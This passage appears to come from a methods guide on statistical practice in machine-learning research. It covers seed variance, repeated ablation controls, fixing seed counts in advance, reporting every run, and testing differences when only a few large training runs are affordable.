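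Repeating the analysis cannot replace repeating the training. If a researcher trains *n* networks and analyses each one with *m* tool seeds, the variance of the average is

*σ*²_training/*n* + *σ*²_tool/(*nm*).

Suppose the standard deviation is 2 points both between networks trained from different seeds and between repeated analyses of the same network. Analysing one network a hundred times gives a standard error of 2.01 points, while analysing ten networks once each gives 0.89.

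Control experiments can also depend on a seed. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looked for the attention heads that let a language model continue a repeated sequence, and tested them by switching them off. As a control, Xu switched off an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. In the billion-parameter model Pythia 1B, accuracy was 4.05 per cent with every head working. It rose to 36.05 per cent in one control, a strange result that could have led to an elaborate explanation.

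Xu then repeated the control on the same trained network with eight more random choices of heads. The eight results averaged 8.02 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8.20 points and a range from 0.65 to 28.30 per cent, so the published value was higher than all of them. In another model, OLMo 1B, eight repeats had a standard deviation of only 0.40 points, and the published value was typical.

Xu recommends at least five seeds when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one enough when the effect is small. Relying on one seed is risky because some of the Pythia controls had small effects, and a researcher who happened to draw one of those would have stopped without finding out how much the control varied. Switching off heads takes very little compute compared with training, so there is little reason not to repeat every control.

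### Fixing the number in advance and reporting every run

Adding seeds until the result is significant produces too many false positives. If a treatment does nothing and a researcher tests at the 5 per cent level after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 seeds per condition, stopping at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive is about 14 per cent. Choosing the number of seeds in advance avoids this. If an experiment has to be extended, the researcher should report the earlier test and apply a stricter threshold. The fifteen-seed result in *Procedural Adversarial Learning* remains significant by a wide margin after such a correction, since doubling a *p*-value below 0.002 gives a value below 0.004.

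Researchers also have to set the criterion for excluding failed runs in advance. Krishnamachari adds that they should never exclude a run because of its score, and that if exclusions change the main result, they should report that result both with and without the excluded runs.

Publishing every score also keeps readers from mistaking the best run for a typical one. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 with randomly assigned rewards to see how much the model could improve at arithmetic without being told which answers were correct. In one group of 16 runs, accuracy started at 13.5 per cent and the best run finished at 80.0, a gain of 66.5 points. The average gain was 4.5 points across all 16 runs and about 0.4 points across the fifteen runs other than the best.

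Mao and colleagues report both the best and the average result and plot every run, but their abstract compares two other checkpoints by their best runs, at 8.5 and 55 per cent. The best result tends to rise with the number of runs, even when the training stays the same. Mao and colleagues also define the quantity they want to measure as an expected result over the randomness of training, which is estimated by the average rather than the best run.

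With many seeds, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, as in the comparison of attention types for modular addition. The size of the difference and its confidence interval should therefore accompany any *p*-value.

### When only one large run is affordable

Researchers often train large models with fewer seeds than small ones. In one set of experiments, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* uses three to five seeds per size for models with up to 64 million parameters, and one to three for those with 163 and 431 million. At the largest sizes, a laboratory may have only one run in each condition, so it can't directly estimate the variation between seeds.

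One option is to borrow the standard deviation between seeds, *σ*, from smaller models. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of *σ*√2, so it must exceed 1.96 × √2, or 2.8, times *σ* to be significant. For 80 per cent power, the true difference has to be about four times *σ*. If *σ* is estimated from five small runs, the significance threshold rises to 2.776 × √2, or 3.9, times the estimate. For example, five runs of a 300-million-parameter model in *Pre-training under infinite compute* had a standard deviation in loss of 0.0082. If that figure also applied to a larger model, two single runs would have to differ by more than 0.032 for the difference to be significant.

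Using a smaller model's standard deviation for a larger model assumes that the spread is the same at both sizes. The evidence from repeated pretraining runs is mixed, since the larger Pythia models made more similar predictions across seeds but also included the only two outliers. A test at the nominal 5 per cent level will have a false-positive rate of 19 per cent if the larger model's standard deviation is 1.5 times the borrowed one, and 33 per cent if it is twice the borrowed one. Measuring the spread at several smaller sizes helps, because a steady trend is safer to extend than a single value.

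The spread also has to come from the same task and a similar condition. Knopov and Shvai found that the standard deviation in accuracy across 25 MultiBERTs fine-tuned on three language tasks was 0.2 points on MNLI, 0.5 on a sentiment test and 6.1 on RTE. A researcher who used the MNLI figure for RTE would underestimate the variation by a factor of about 30. The grammar experiments showed that changing the training data can also alter the spread.

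If the laboratory can afford a few large runs, it can put most of them into the untreated condition. With one treated run and *m* untreated runs, the difference must exceed

*t* × √(1 + 1/*m*)

times the standard deviation of the untreated runs, where *t* is the critical value for *m* − 1 degrees of freedom. This comes to 5.0 standard deviations with three untreated runs, 3.0 with five and 2.4 with ten. The laboratory then doesn't have to borrow a figure from another size, though it must still assume that the treatment leaves the spread unchanged. Retraining only part of the large model, as Zhao and colleagues did, is cheaper still but leaves out any variation that arose in the inherited layers.

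None of this helps much with all-or-nothing properties, because the success probability can change with network size. If a single large network has the property, the recipe can produce it at that size. But one success in one run excludes only success probabilities below 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, so we would still know almost nothing about how often the recipe would succeed again.
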